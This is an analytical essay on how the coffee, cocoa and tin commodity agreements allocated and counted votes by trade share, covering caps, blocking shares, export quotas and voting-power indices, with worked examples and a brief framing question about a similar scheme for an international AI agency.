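# Voting by production and trade share in the coffee, cocoa and tin agreements, and what it suggests for an AI agency

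## How commodity agreements divide and count votes

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between states that export a commodity, such as coffee, cocoa or tin, and states that import it, run by a council of its members. *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a U.S. International Trade Commission report to a Senate subcommittee, defines such an agreement by six features: it has several member states, includes both producers and consumers, covers one commodity or a few related ones, has an aim such as steady prices or assured supply, uses economic mechanisms to reach that aim, and has a central council to administer it. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, does not qualify because no consuming country belongs.

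Governments created nearly 30 commodity agreements in the twentieth century, according to John Baffes and Shane Streifel in the World Bank's *New shocks, old tools*. Agreements made before the Second World War typically had only producers as members, while later ones also included importers. Most collapsed, but the coffee and cocoa organisations have outlived their price controls, as the two economists recount in the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*. Both organisations still divide votes by trade.

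The coffee and cocoa agreements divided their members into exporters and importers, and the tin agreements divided theirs into producers and consumers. Because sellers generally want a higher price than buyers, the agreements usually gave each class 1,000 votes, however many states were in it, and divided those votes among its members mainly by market share. A very large exporter therefore got many votes, but all of them came out of the exporters' 1,000.

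An international AI agency could divide its votes in the same way, using each state's share of semiconductor output instead of its share of coffee exports or tin production. How far does the record of the coffee, cocoa and tin councils support this?

### What a council decides

The most important votes decide the price range, how much exporters may sell, and when to buy for or sell from a common stock. A council also passes a budget, appoints the head of its staff and can suspend members that do not pay. Under the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)*, each member paid one two-thousandth of the administrative budget for every vote it held, and dues in the coffee agreements also follow votes. A government that overstated its exports to gain votes would also have raised its own dues, though these were probably small compared with the value of a say over prices.

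An export quota is the amount an exporting member may sell in a period under the agreement. *The International Coffee Agreement*, Bilder's history of how governments negotiated the 1962 treaty, describes quotas as the treaty's most important feature, intended to limit the coffee put on the market to estimated demand. The council estimates what importing members will buy, sets a global quota based on that estimate and divides it among the exporters. Under the *International Coffee Agreement, 1983*, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1983), an exporter could normally ship a quarter of its annual quota every three months, and the council could raise or cut quotas as prices moved. An exporter that exceeded its quota had 110 per cent of the excess deducted from later quotas, and on the third offence it also lost its voting rights. Quotas depend on knowing which country produced the coffee, so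 each export shipment needed a certificate of origin naming that country. The U.S. International Trade Commission pointed to two persistent weaknesses of quotas: members are under great pressure to evade them, and producers outside the agreement have a strong incentive to expand.

A buffer stock is a store of the commodity that the council adds to when prices are low and sells from when they are high. In the Sixth Tin Agreement, the council set a floor price and a ceiling 30 per cent above it, with three equal bands in between. If the floor is 100, the bands run from 100 to 110, 110 to 120 and 120 to 130. At 100 or below, the stock's manager had to offer to buy tin until the price recovered or the money ran out, unless the council ordered otherwise. At 130 or above, the manager had to sell until the price fell or the tin ran out. The manager could be a net buyer in the bottom band and a net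 seller in the top one, but could trade in the middle band only if two-thirds of the votes in each class allowed it. The Commission found in 1975 that buffer stocks had failed to hold ceilings and had done somewhat better with floors. The tin council could also restrict exports through quotas, which could spare the stock's cash. This took a two-thirds vote in each class once the stock was 70 per cent full of metal, and a simple majority in each once it was 80 per cent full.

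### The formula

Each member of a class first receives the same small number of basic votes whatever its trade, usually five. (The tin agreements have the term "initial votes" for these.) The votes left over are proportional votes, which members receive according to their share of the class's trade, production or consumption. With *n* members in a class, *b* basic votes each and a market share of *s*, a member holds

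*b* + (1000 − *nb*) × *s*

votes, rounded to a whole number and subject to a cap where the treaty has one. The negotiators of different treaties chose different measures for *s*: mine production for tin producers, for instance, average export volume for coffee exporters, and in the UK Government's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024) an equal mix of volume and value.

Basic votes favour small traders. The formula gives a member more than a straight proportional share, 1000*s*, exactly when *s* is below 1/*n*, the average share in the class. The more members there are, the more votes the basic allotment uses up and the more the large traders lose. The International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2025/26* (2025) lists 42 exporting members, so basic votes take 210 of the 1,000 and leave 790. Brazil, with 40.53 per cent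 of the exports, gets 320 proportional votes and 5 basic ones, 325 in all, where a purely proportional rule would have given it 405. Gabon, with no recorded exports over the four years behind the table, gets 5. (Rounding leaves the exporters with 998 votes in total rather than 1,000.) The 1983 coffee agreement limited this effect by capping basic votes at 150 in each class.

In a hypothetical class of four exporters, A, B, C and D have 60, 25, 10 and 5 per cent of exports and five basic votes each. The basic votes account for 20 of the 1,000 votes, and the other 980 are distributed in proportion to exports. A holds 5 + 588 = 593 votes, B holds 5 + 245 = 250, C holds 5 + 98 = 103 and D holds 5 + 49 = 54. With only four members, the basic votes have little effect, and vote shares stay close to export shares.

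### Distributed majorities and blocking shares

A distributed majority requires a proposal to win a majority among exporters and a majority among importers, counted separately. Suppose a treaty requires two-thirds in each class. If importers cast all 1,000 of their votes in favour and exporters split 600 to 400 in favour, the proposal fails, even though it has 1,600 of the 2,000 votes, or 80 per cent.

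The blocking share is the share of votes in one class that is enough to defeat a proposal. It depends on the majority required. If the members of a class cast all 1,000 of their votes, the figures are these:

| Majority required in each class | Votes needed to pass | Votes enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (more than half) | 501 | 500 |
| Two-thirds | 667 | 334 |
| 70 per cent | 700 | 301 |

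The tin council and the 1983 coffee council used simple majorities by default and required two-thirds for more important matters, including every decision on coffee quotas. The 70 per cent rule appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2007* (2019), the British government's printing of that treaty. The 1994 coffee treaty, printed in the Irish Treaty Series' *International Coffee Agreement* (2007), requires more than two-thirds, while the International Cocoa Organization's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as Amended, 2022* (2023) requires at least two-thirds. These two rules give the same result when members cast 1,000 votes, because two-thirds of 1,000 is not a whole number, but if members cast 900, a proposal with exactly 600 passes under the cocoa rule and fails under the coffee one.

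In the invented class, A's 593 votes are enough to decide any simple-majority vote among the exporters. On a two-thirds decision, A can block anything but needs B or C to pass anything. A and B have 843 votes together, and A and C have 696. B, with 250, cannot block alone. Even a small rise in the requirement, from 66.7 to 70 per cent, changes who has to be consulted here. A and C then fall four votes short, so B can block with the help of D, the smallest exporter.

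All these figures assume that every member votes. The tin, coffee and cocoa treaties define majorities as shares of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, so each abstention lowers the number of votes needed to block a decision.

### What a cap does

A vote cap is the most votes one member may hold, and the other members of its class share any excess. The cap was 450 votes in the Sixth Tin Agreement and 400 in the 1983 coffee agreement, and it is 400 for an individual state in the cocoa agreement. The 2007 coffee agreement has a much higher cap, just under two-thirds of the class's votes, which at present limits only the European Union.

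If the invented class has a cap of 400 votes per member, A gives up 193 votes. B, C and D divide these in proportion to their market shares, a ratio of 25 to 10 to 5, so B receives about 121, C about 48 and D about 24.

| Exporter | Market share | Votes without a cap | Votes with a cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 593 | 400 |
| B | 25% | 250 | 371 |
| C | 10% | 103 | 151 |
| D | 5% | 54 | 78 |

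Under the cap, A can no longer win a simple majority of the exporters' votes alone, but any two of A, B and C together can.

Two-thirds decisions come out differently. B now has 371 votes, more than the 334 needed to block, so it gains a veto. A, with 400, keeps the veto it already had. Nothing passes without both of them, and their combined 771 votes are enough to pass a decision, so C and D have no influence when everyone votes. C has lost influence even though its votes rose by nearly half, from 103 to 151, because before the cap it could give A a two-thirds majority over B's objection. A member's votes are a poor guide to its power unless one also knows the majority required and how the other votes are distributed.

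B's veto depends as much on how the excess votes are shared out as on the cap itself. If the three smaller exporters had split A's 193 surplus votes equally, B would hold about 314, too few to block a two-thirds decision but enough to block a 70 per cent one. The cocoa treaty requires the proportional method, under which the second-largest trader always receives the largest part of the surplus. Sometimes this pushes the second-largest trader over the cap too. If B's share had been 30 per cent, with C and D dividing the other 10, B would have reached 444 votes, and the votes above the cap would have had to be shared out again.

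Proxy voting can change this arithmetic. A member may authorise another in its class to cast its votes, and under both the 1983 coffee agreement and the cocoa agreement the cap does not apply to votes cast for others. If C gave A its proxy, A would cast 551 votes, again a simple majority. Under the cocoa agreement, however, A would have to cast C's 151 votes as C instructed.

The other rule, on repeat votes, could break a lone veto. Under the 1983 coffee agreement, when no more than three exporters or three importers had defeated a proposal that needed a two-thirds majority, the council could vote again within 48 hours, and once more within a further 24 if no more than two still blocked it. If only one exporter or importer blocked it at the third vote, the proposal passed. Holding each repeat vote required a majority of the members present and a simple distributed majority of votes. In the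 capped class, B therefore cannot sustain a veto alone. A, C and D have 629 votes between them and can force the repeats, so B needs at least one ally, however small, to hold out with it through the third vote. A also needs an ally once the cap applies. Without the cap, A's 593 votes would have been enough to refuse a repeat vote and preserve its veto.

Negotiators dropped the third vote from the later treaties. Under the 2007 coffee agreement and the amended cocoa agreement, members first try to reach consensus. If a proposal is then narrowly defeated, they can vote on it once more, and a second defeat is final. Under these rules, one member with a blocking share can defeat a proposal alone, which presumably gives it more bargaining power while members are still seeking consensus.

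## From producer cartels to equal votes for consumers, 1931 to 1981

For most of the 1930s, the governments of tin-producing countries managed the tin trade without giving consuming countries a vote. Prices had collapsed with the Depression, and a voluntary scheme among mining companies had failed because too few joined. In 1931 Malaya, Nigeria, Bolivia and the Netherlands East Indies, which together had mined 85 per cent of the world's tin in 1929, adopted compulsory quotas, and each government enforced its own. More producers joined later, and by 1940 the members mined 90 per cent of the world's tin, according to Plodpradista's master's thesis, *The International Tin Council and Its Alternatives* (c. 1980).

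From 1937 the cartel's committee let representatives of American and British consumers attend its meetings and advise it on stocks and consumption, but not vote. The Americans complained that prices were too high and would drive users to substitutes, and they wanted a firm estimate of production costs as a basis for setting prices. Nobody produced one while the cartel lasted, according to Witzig's *Operation of the International Tin Agreement*, a U.S. Bureau of Mines circular. Importing states had learned that they had little influence over the price if they could attend meetings but not vote.

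### The Havana rule and the wheat votes

After the Second World War, governments drew up the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, dated 24 March 1948. The major powers never ratified it, but its chapter on commodity agreements became the accepted guide to writing such agreements. Article 63 required that importing countries together have as many votes as exporting countries on "substantive matters". A country that did not fit neatly into either class was to have an "appropriate voice" within those classes.

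The rule applied to agreements that controlled trade or prices. Governments could make one only after finding that a burdensome surplus or widespread unemployment existed or was expected, and that the market would not correct it soon enough. No agreement could run for more than five years without renewal. In effect, the charter let producers seek protection from low prices only if their customers held half the votes.

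It left open how to divide the votes within each class and whether to count the two classes separately. If a council counts all 2,000 votes together, a class that votes as a bloc needs only one defector from the other side to win. Each side has a veto only if the council requires a distributed majority, which is a separate majority in each class.

The wheat agreement of 1949, printed in the Commonwealth of Australia's *International Wheat Agreement Act 1949* (1949), used both methods. Importers as a group had 1,000 votes in the council, and so did exporters. There were no basic votes and no vote cap, but every country had at least one vote. Governments divided the votes by guaranteed quantities. A country's guaranteed quantity was the most wheat that the council could require it to sell at the treaty's maximum price, if it was an exporter, or to buy at the minimum price, if it was an importer.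 Countries with more votes therefore had larger obligations, which is not true when votes are based on trade statistics.

If every listed country joined, Canada would have about 445 of the exporters' votes, the United States 368, Australia 175, France 7 and Uruguay 4. Britain would have about 388 of the importers' votes, and Liberia would have one. Most decisions needed only a majority of all votes cast, so the importers could have outvoted the other four exporters if Uruguay had sided with them. Some decisions, such as cutting other importers' guaranteed purchases to help a country in critical need, needed two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers' votes. Canada, the United States and Britain could each have blocked those decisions alone.

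### The First Tin Agreement

An international study group began work on a new tin treaty in 1947, guided by the Havana principles. Governments signed the treaty in 1954, and it entered into force in July 1956. HMSO's *International Tin Agreement* (1956) followed the usual pattern of 1,000 votes per class and five basic votes per member, with a vote cap of 490.

The treaty used three kinds of majority:

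- A simple majority of all votes, counted together, was enough for ordinary business.
- A simple distributed majority set the floor and ceiling prices and the export quotas.
- A two-thirds distributed majority chose the chairman and delegated the council's powers to committees.

Some rules were less even-handed. An amendment had to be ratified by every producing member, but only by consumers with two-thirds of the consumer votes, perhaps because only producers had to pay into the buffer stock. If exchange rates moved sharply, two-thirds of either class could suspend the buffer stock's operations without the other's consent.

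The cap affected only the United States, which used more than half of the tin consumed by the countries listed in the treaty. The formula would have given it 501 of the consumers' votes, exactly enough for a majority, and the cap cut this to 490. But the United States did not join. According to *Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory 1990), it wanted no limit on its freedom to manage its strategic stockpile, which by 1955 held about two years' worth of world consumption.

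The treaty could take effect without the United States because ratification required consuming countries with only 333 votes. It also required producers with 900, so Malaya, Bolivia and Indonesia each had to take part. The consumers that joined accounted for only about 40 per cent of world consumption, by Plodpradista's figure, but they still shared the full 1,000 votes. Based on the eleven founding consumers that Mallory lists and the tonnages in the treaty, Britain would have had about 428 votes instead of 145, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

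Britain, a consumer, also had an interest among the producers. Malaya and Nigeria were still British dependencies in 1956, and together they held more than 400 of the producers' votes. Belgium, another consumer, ruled the Belgian Congo, a producer. The colonies had separate delegates, but giving producers and consumers equal votes did not guarantee that the two groups of governments were independent of each other.

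### Who could block what in 1960

A producer's percentage determined its votes, its share of any export quota and its contribution to the buffer stock. The council revised these percentages regularly. *International Tin Council* (1960), a summary in the journal *International Organization*, gives the percentages from 1 July 1960 as 38.20 for Malaya, 19.00 for Indonesia, 18.43 for Bolivia, 9.17 for the Belgian Congo, 9.00 for Thailand and 6.20 for Nigeria. Bolivia had lost almost one percentage point since 1959, which was divided among the other five producers.

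The next table compares the votes that follow from these percentages with those in the original treaty and in Witzig's list for October 1979.

| Producing member | 1954 treaty | July 1960 (calculated) | October 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, later Malaysia | 360 | 376 | 363 |
| Indonesia | 213 | 189 | 159 |
| Bolivia | 213 | 184 | 189 |
| Belgian Congo, later Zaire | 90 | 94 | 26 |
| Thailand | 66 | 92 | 167 |
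| Nigeria | 58 | 65 | 27 |
| Australia | – | – | 69 |

Blocking a two-thirds decision took 334 votes. Malaya had enough to do it by itself in 1960, and Malaysia still did in 1979. No other producer had enough in either year. In 1960 Indonesia and Bolivia could block a decision together, and either of them could also do it with any two of the three smaller producers.

However, Malaya could not by itself veto the most important decisions, which were on prices and export quotas. These needed only a simple majority in each class. Blocking them took 500 votes, so Malaya needed the support of Indonesia, Bolivia or any two of the other three producers. Together, the five producers other than Malaya had 624 votes and could adopt a price or a quota against its wishes if the consumers agreed.

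### From the Second Agreement to the Fifth

The Second Agreement, which took effect in 1961, made a simple distributed majority the default for any decision without its own rule (HMSO, *Second International Tin Agreement*, 1962). Either producers or consumers could now block even ordinary business. This mutual veto went further than the equal votes the Havana Charter had asked for.

The same treaty lowered the cap to 450 and required a two-thirds majority for more decisions, including appointing the members of a committee with delegated powers and dividing the price range into unequal bands. By 1976, any change to the rules for recalculating producers' percentages also needed a two-thirds majority, as shown in the Dutch government's printing of the treaty that took effect that year (Tractatenblad, *Fifth International Tin Agreement*, 1976). Witzig notes that changing how much tin the buffer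 stock had to hold before the council could restrict exports required two-thirds of each class.

It is less clear whether prices and export quotas ever moved into this group before 1981. The Fifth Agreement kept the simple distributed majority as its default, and it listed prices and export controls among the simple-majority powers that the council could not delegate to a committee. Plodpradista states that both needed two-thirds under that agreement, but the treaty text is better evidence. Under its rules, the largest producer still had no veto of its own over prices.

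Members could also change class. Under the First Agreement each government declared its own class when it ratified, whereas under the Fifth the council assigned the class with the country's consent. Australia belonged to the first three agreements as a consumer and became a producing member under the Fourth, which began in 1971. It used a good deal of its own tin, so the council based Australia's votes on exports instead of mine output.

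The Soviet Union mined about 33,000 tonnes of tin in 1978, more than Bolivia, but it used even more than it mined and therefore sat with the consumers. Other consumers' votes were based on their consumption. The Soviet government did not publish its consumption, and evidently accepted fewer votes rather than disclose it. At its request, the council used an estimate of Soviet imports instead, and Witzig writes that this considerably reduced Soviet voting power.

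### What American entry did to the other consumers

The United States first joined in 1976, under the Fifth Agreement. By then it accounted for 28.42 per cent of the consuming members' total, so the formula gave it 257 votes, far below both the cap and the 490 it could have had in the 1950s. All 257 came from the other consumers rather than the producers.

Witzig's table shows the votes of all 23 consumers in July 1979. To isolate the effect of American membership, the last column below applies the same formula to the 22 consumers other than the United States. Its figures are calculated for 1979 and are not the votes that these countries actually held before 1976.

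| Consuming member | Votes in July 1979 | Votes without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 257 | – |
| Japan | 165 | 230 |
| West Germany | 78 | 107 |
| United Kingdom | 73 | 100 |
| Soviet Union | 60 | 82 |
| France | 58 | 80 |
| Ireland | 5 | 6 |

The larger consumers each lost more than a quarter of their votes. Ireland lost only one, because nearly all its votes were basic votes.

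The change in blocking power was sharper. Japan and West Germany together would have had 337 votes without the United States in the class, just enough to block a two-thirds decision. With the United States in it, they had 243. The nine states of the European Community would have had about 411 votes, comfortably enough to block, but instead had 304, which was 30 too few. The United States could not block a two-thirds decision alone, but it could with either Japan or West Germany. Together, these three countries had exactly 500 votes, enough to stop any change in prices.

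American membership mattered because of the country's tin stockpile as well as its votes. Plodpradista reports a simulation by the economists Smith and Schink of the tin market from 1956 to 1973. With no sales or purchases by either the buffer stock or the American stockpile, real prices changed by an average of 10.4 per cent a year. The buffer stock alone reduced this to 9.4 per cent, and the two together to 6.9 per cent. For much of that period, then, the American government had more influence on price swings than the council did, despite having no votes. The United States kept control of its stockpile after joining, because the Fifth Agreement required a member to consult the council before selling but not to obtain its approval.

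### The arguments over parity

The main argument for parity is that it stops a commodity agreement from becoming a cartel. Producers could not raise the floor price or restrict exports unless consumers holding a majority of the consumer votes agreed. Plodpradista, writing from the producers' point of view, accepted that the consumers' presence had made artificial price increases rare and moderate. Parity also gave consumers a reason to join. Both classes could expect steadier prices, which make investment less risky.

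The objection is that either side can block any decision. Plodpradista gives the late 1970s as an example. The buffer stock ran out of tin in early 1977, and the market price then stayed above the council's ceiling for more than three years. Producers wanted to raise the price range enough to include the market price, but consumers used their votes to prevent it. Because the range stayed so low, the council had no chance to buy tin and so had none to sell when prices rose further.

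This shows that parity can make a council ineffective, though it did not block every decision. The council did raise its price range during these years, but too little and too late. Two classes with equal votes can also have quite unequal power, depending on what happens when they fail to agree. A price range stays in force until the council changes it, and consumers had resisted any automatic adjustment for inflation, so delay suited them when prices were rising. When prices were falling, delay could suit producers, because the floor price stayed where it was for as long as the buffer stock had money to defend it. Export quotas, by contrast, lapsed unless the council renewed them each quarter, at least under the First Agreement.

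The costs were also split unequally, because producers had to finance the buffer stock while consumers could choose whether to contribute. By 1980, eight consuming members had given money and the United States had agreed to give tin. The other consuming members had paid nothing but still had a say in how the council used the stock.

Plodpradista thought that a council with equal votes should not have lasted so long if each side had voted purely in its own interest. He attributed its survival to consumer governments often putting foreign policy ahead of cheap tin, which left producers dependent on them. Mallory's account gives this some support, since many of the founding consumers had colonial or commercial ties to producers. If that is right, the council's survival owes less to equal voting than to the political relations behind it. Plodpradista also argued that the treaties lasted partly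 because they were loose. Stricter rules might have worked better, but governments might never have agreed to them.

His own remedy included tying the price range to inflation, which would have removed one recurring dispute from the voting. When governments negotiated a sixth agreement, they also disagreed about export controls. Consumers, above all the United States, wanted to abolish them, while producers regarded them as the only effective defence against a lasting fall in prices. In January 1981, with the talks in difficulty, the council's members voted to extend the Fifth Agreement for a year.

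## Coffee votes and export quotas, 1962 to 1989

In the tin agreements, one percentage determined both a producer's votes and its share of any export quota. The link was circular in the 1962 coffee agreement, where an exporter's proportional votes depended on its quota and the council used those votes to decide quotas. Later coffee treaties based votes on past exports instead, but quotas had often limited those exports, so quotas still affected votes.

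### How the 1962 agreement limited exports

The wholesale price of coffee had fallen from about 79 cents a pound in 1954 to less than 35 cents in 1962, according to Bilder, who served on the American delegation that negotiated the treaty. Unsold stocks had reached about 66 million bags of 60 kilograms, when the world was exporting about 45 million bags a year.

An annex to the *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (United Nations, 1963) gave each exporter a basic export quota. These quotas totaled 45.6 million bags, including 18 million for Brazil and 6 million for Colombia. Each year the council set every exporter's annual quota at the same percentage of its basic quota. The treaty fixed the first year's percentage at 99, which allowed about 45.1 million bags in total. Bilder puts exportable production that year at 53 million bags, nearly 8 million more than the quotas allowed. Exporters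 could sell some of this surplus outside the quotas in listed "new markets", which included Japan and the Soviet Union.

Because the same percentage applied to every exporter, the annual vote set how much coffee they could sell in total but didn't change their shares. The council could change the shares only by revising the basic quotas, which it was to review in 1965. A revision needed two-thirds of the votes in each class, and without one the original quotas stayed in effect. Exporters or importers with enough votes to block a revision could therefore preserve the existing division of quotas, and with it the division of exporters' votes.

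Importing members had influence over the system beyond their votes, because they were to refuse members' coffee that arrived without a certificate of origin. In its report on a bill to let the President refuse such coffee, the U.S. Senate Finance Committee noted that this power would help exporting countries police their quotas.

### Four versions of the formula

The next table sets out the rules for exporters in the four agreements that had quotas.

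| Agreement | Basis of proportional votes | Basic votes | Vote cap | Majority for quota decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Basic export quota | 5 each, at most 150 in the class | 400 | Two-thirds in each class, with an exception for sudden price movements |
| 1968 | Basic export quota | Same | 400 | Same as 1962 |
| 1976 | Average exports to importing members over four coffee years | Same | 400 | Two-thirds in each class |
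| 1983 | Average past exports | Same | 400 | Two-thirds in each class |

The exception in the first two treaties allowed a simple majority in each class to change the total of the quarterly quotas when prices rose or fell sharply and quickly. In the 1962, 1968 and 1976 treaties, importers' proportional votes depended on their average imports over the previous three years, so importers had no equivalent of the exporters' circle.

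The second treaty (United Nations 1968) kept the link between quotas and votes and made it harsher for the smallest exporters. A country that had been exporting fewer than 100,000 bags a year received an ordinary annual quota but no basic quota, so it had only basic votes.

Tractatenblad's *International Coffee Agreement 1976* (1976) changed the basis for votes. Until the end of 1977, votes depended on exports to importing members in the four coffee years from 1968/69 to 1971/72. These were the first four years of quotas under the 1968 agreement, so the "past exports" largely matched the old quotas. From 1978 the four-year period moved forward annually, but it skipped 1972/73 to 1975/76, a period almost entirely without quotas. Exporters therefore gained no votes from expanding their sales in those years.

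The new basis did make votes easier to lose. Under the first two treaties, a country with a bad harvest kept its votes because it kept its basic quota. After 1976, a country that failed to fill its quota lowered its export average, and exporters with spare coffee could take over part of the unused quota.

For a few years the circle was broken altogether. Prices were high after a severe frost in Brazil in 1975, and quotas did not return until the 1980/81 coffee year. The votes for 1981 therefore rested on four years in which exporters had sold as much as they could. Once quotas were back, each new year that entered the average was again a year of limited exports. (The 1994 agreement, in the Irish Treaty Series, counts exports to all destinations and has no quotas to limit them.)

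### An exporter whose crop grows

Suppose an exporter has 2 per cent of all quotas, or 1 million bags out of 50 million. If its class has 850 proportional votes to divide, it holds 17. Its exportable crop then doubles to 2 million bags, while the other exporters' crops stay the same.

Under the 1962 rules, an exporter with a basic quota of 1 million bags gains no votes by producing a second million. Its quota stays the same, and it must store the extra coffee, destroy it or sell it in a new market, none of which counts towards votes. Basing votes on past exports would not change this by itself, because the exporter can ship only 1 million bags a year to importing members, so its average stays at 1 million.

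The 1976 treaty partly solved this problem by dividing quotas into two parts. It allocated at least 70 per cent of the total according to past exports and the rest according to each exporter's share of verified stocks. In the example, the exporter initially gets 700,000 bags from the first part and 300,000 from the second. If its unsold coffee raises its share of stocks from 2 to 4 per cent, the second part rises to 600,000 bags and its total quota to 1.3 million. Its votes then rise slowly as the higher exports enter the four-year average.

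| Basis of votes | Proportional votes at first | Four years after the crop doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quota (1962 and 1968) | 17 | 17 |
| Past exports, with a fixed quota share | 17 | 17 |
| Past exports, with 30 per cent of quotas based on stocks (1976) | 17 | 22 |
| Exportable production (not used in any coffee treaty) | 17 | 33 |

The exporter has doubled its output and gained at most five votes. Any votes it gained came from stockpiling unsold coffee, even though the treaty was meant to prevent surpluses.

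In some cases, negotiators deliberately separated votes from exports. The 1962 annex allowed Rwanda and Burundi, which shared a basic quota of 340,000 bags, to export up to 565,000 in the third year if they could show that they had the coffee. Congo (Leopoldville), with a basic quota of 700,000, could export up to 900,000 in the first year and 20 per cent more each year after that, or nearly 1.3 million by the third. A footnote ruled out counting any of these increases towards votes. If they had counted, Congo would have gained about 11 votes and Brazil would have lost a few.

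Ghana's position under the 1968 agreement was similar. The International Coffee Organization (1968) listed it among the exporters without a basic quota and gave it an export quota of 51,000 bags for 1968/69. That quota could grow by a tenth of that amount each year, but Ghana's votes could not grow until the quota reached 100,000 bags. Even Liberia, which started at 60,000 bags, would have needed seven years to reach that level, longer than the agreement's five-year term.

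Basing votes on production would have given governments one more reason to plant trees, when the 1962 agreement was supposed to reduce overproduction. The council could deny quota increases to a producer that had no effective programme for restraining its crop. But the system also held back exporters with low costs, or with coffee that buyers had come to prefer, in the same way as those that had simply planted too much.

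### Who could block a quota decision

If all 37 exporters listed in the treaty's basic quotas had joined separately, the limit of 150 basic votes would have allowed four each, leaving 852 votes to divide according to quota.

| Exporter | Share of basic quotas, 1962 | Share of world exports, 1961 | Calculated votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 39.5% | 39.2% | 340 |
| Colombia | 13.2% | 13.1% | 116 |
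| Ivory Coast | 5.1% | 6.0% | 47 |
| Portugal (mainly Angola) | 4.8% | 4.5% | 45 |
| Uganda | 4.1% | 4.2% | 39 |
| Mexico | 3.3% | 3.5% | 32 |
| El Salvador | 3.1% | 3.3% | 31 |
| Guatemala | 2.9% | 2.9% | 29 |

Brazil had just enough votes to block a two-thirds decision, which took 334. If its basic quota had been roughly 600,000 bags smaller it would have fallen short. (In practice some exporters were slow to join, and each absence raised Brazil's total, up to the cap of 400.)

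Brazil could have had anything from about 311 to 400 votes, depending on which of several reasonable measures the negotiators picked. Bilder gives it 36 per cent of world exports in the coffee year 1961/62, a slightly later period than the calendar year in the table. On that figure it would have had about 311 votes and no veto of its own. He also gives it 48 per cent of exportable production, which would have taken it above the 400-vote cap.

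Colombia was the second-largest exporter by a wide margin, but it was far from having a veto. It needed all six of the next-largest exporters in the table to block a quota decision without Brazil. Colombia, Brazil and Ivory Coast together held a simple majority of the exporters' votes.

The United States was in a stronger position among importers than Brazil was among exporters. The twelve original importing members took 81.5 per cent of world imports in 1961, and the United States alone took 51.7 per cent. On those figures, it would have had about 600 of the importers' votes without a cap, enough to decide any simple-majority vote among them by itself. The cap held it to 400, so it could not control ordinary decisions alone but could still block quotas.

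Neither veto was quite absolute. The first coffee agreement had the same rule on repeat votes as the 1983 treaty, so Brazil and the United States each needed one ally in their own class, however small. Countries that bought or sold so much coffee cannot have found this hard to arrange.

Amending the treaty was harder than setting a quota. It required acceptance by three-quarters of the exporting countries, holding 85 per cent of exporters' votes, and by three-quarters of the importing countries, holding 80 per cent of importers' votes. Brazil and the United States could each block an amendment alone, as could Colombia and Ivory Coast acting together.

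### Measuring voting power

A veto gives a member more power than its share of the votes, and political scientists have devised indices to measure the difference. The best-known, the Shapley–Shubik index, assumes that the members of a class come out in favour of a proposal one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the required majority is pivotal. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

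In the invented class of four exporters, without a cap, a two-thirds decision needs A and either B or C. D's vote never changes the result, so only the order of the other three matters, and there are six possible orders. A is pivotal in the four in which it does not come first. In the other two, whichever of B and C comes second is pivotal. The index is therefore two-thirds for A, one-sixth each for B and C, and zero for D. B has the same power as C, although B has 250 votes and C has 103.

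Brazil has only 34 per cent of the votes, but its index among the 37 exporters is slightly more than one half. The others have 660 votes, so they cannot reach 667 without Brazil, and Brazil is pivotal whenever the exporters ahead of it have at least 327. Reversing any order puts the exporters that were behind Brazil ahead of it, so the votes ahead of Brazil in the two orders add up to 660. At least one order in each pair therefore has 330 or more votes ahead of Brazil, which makes Brazil pivotal in at least half of all orders. If the smaller exporters are treated as a mass of very small voters, Colombia's index is about a tenth, a little below its 11.6 per cent of the votes.

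The repeat-vote rule lowers Brazil's index by less than three percentage points, because it matters only when Brazil is the last exporter to agree, which happens in one of every 37 orders.

However, the index treats every order as equally likely, whereas coffee exporters organised in groups. Bilder describes an organised group of thirteen Latin American producers, an African group, and a subgroup of franc-zone countries with privileged access to the French market. Under the 1962 treaty, exporters with a common coffee policy could join as one member and cast their quota votes together. Eight franc-zone countries in the annex had 9.4 per cent of the basic quotas between them, so as a single member they would have had about 85 votes. The index also covers only the exporters, but the importers had to agree to decisions as well.

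### Did votes determine quotas?

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien studied this question in 1985 by comparing exporters' voting power with their quota shares. Any such comparison has to account for the circularity in the formula. Under the first two treaties, a country with a large quota had many votes by definition, so a close match between the two doesn't show which caused the other.

The first quotas came before the weighted votes. Governments bargained over the quotas at a United Nations conference in the summer of 1962, where each country had one vote. According to Bilder, the smaller traders meant to make full use of this advantage. The major traders wanted a committee of only twelve or fourteen countries to handle quotas and prices, but the smaller producers objected, and the conference settled on sixteen. The main participants reached their final bargain on quotas at about 5:30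 a.m. on 24 August, a day before the conference went into recess. Several delegations then attacked the quotas they had received.

Weighted votes cannot have produced that bargain, since no one had any yet. The 1962 quota shares were nonetheless close to the 1961 export shares. Reallocating only about 3 per cent of the total would make them identical, and Brazil's two shares differ by less than half a percentage point. If Brazil's quota had matched its eventual voting power, it would have received about half the total.

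Ecuador's basic quota was 45 per cent above its 1961 exports, while India's was a third below. A seat on the committee does not seem to explain the difference, because India and Ivory Coast both had seats and got quotas below their 1961 exports, whereas Ecuador had none. One year's exports are a rough baseline, though, since coffee harvests vary so much.

Brazil's leverage in 1962 came from its stocks, which held enough coffee to supply the world for more than a year. Bilder notes that Brazil could have caused serious difficulties for other producers in a price war. The United States had leverage because no agreement could work without the largest buyer. The rule for bringing the treaty into force reflected the importance of both countries, since it required the participation of countries with 80 per cent of 1961 exports and 80 per cent of 1961 imports. Brazil and the United States were the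 only countries that could single-handedly keep the treaty from taking effect.

After 1962, votes are harder to separate from market size. The council approved the text of the 1968 agreement, so governments negotiated new quotas inside a body where their old quotas had given them votes. A country that disliked the proposed division could use its votes to resist it. Negotiators also kept writing quotas into the treaties. The 1983 agreement, as printed by the British government, had an annex listing each larger exporter's share for the first year.

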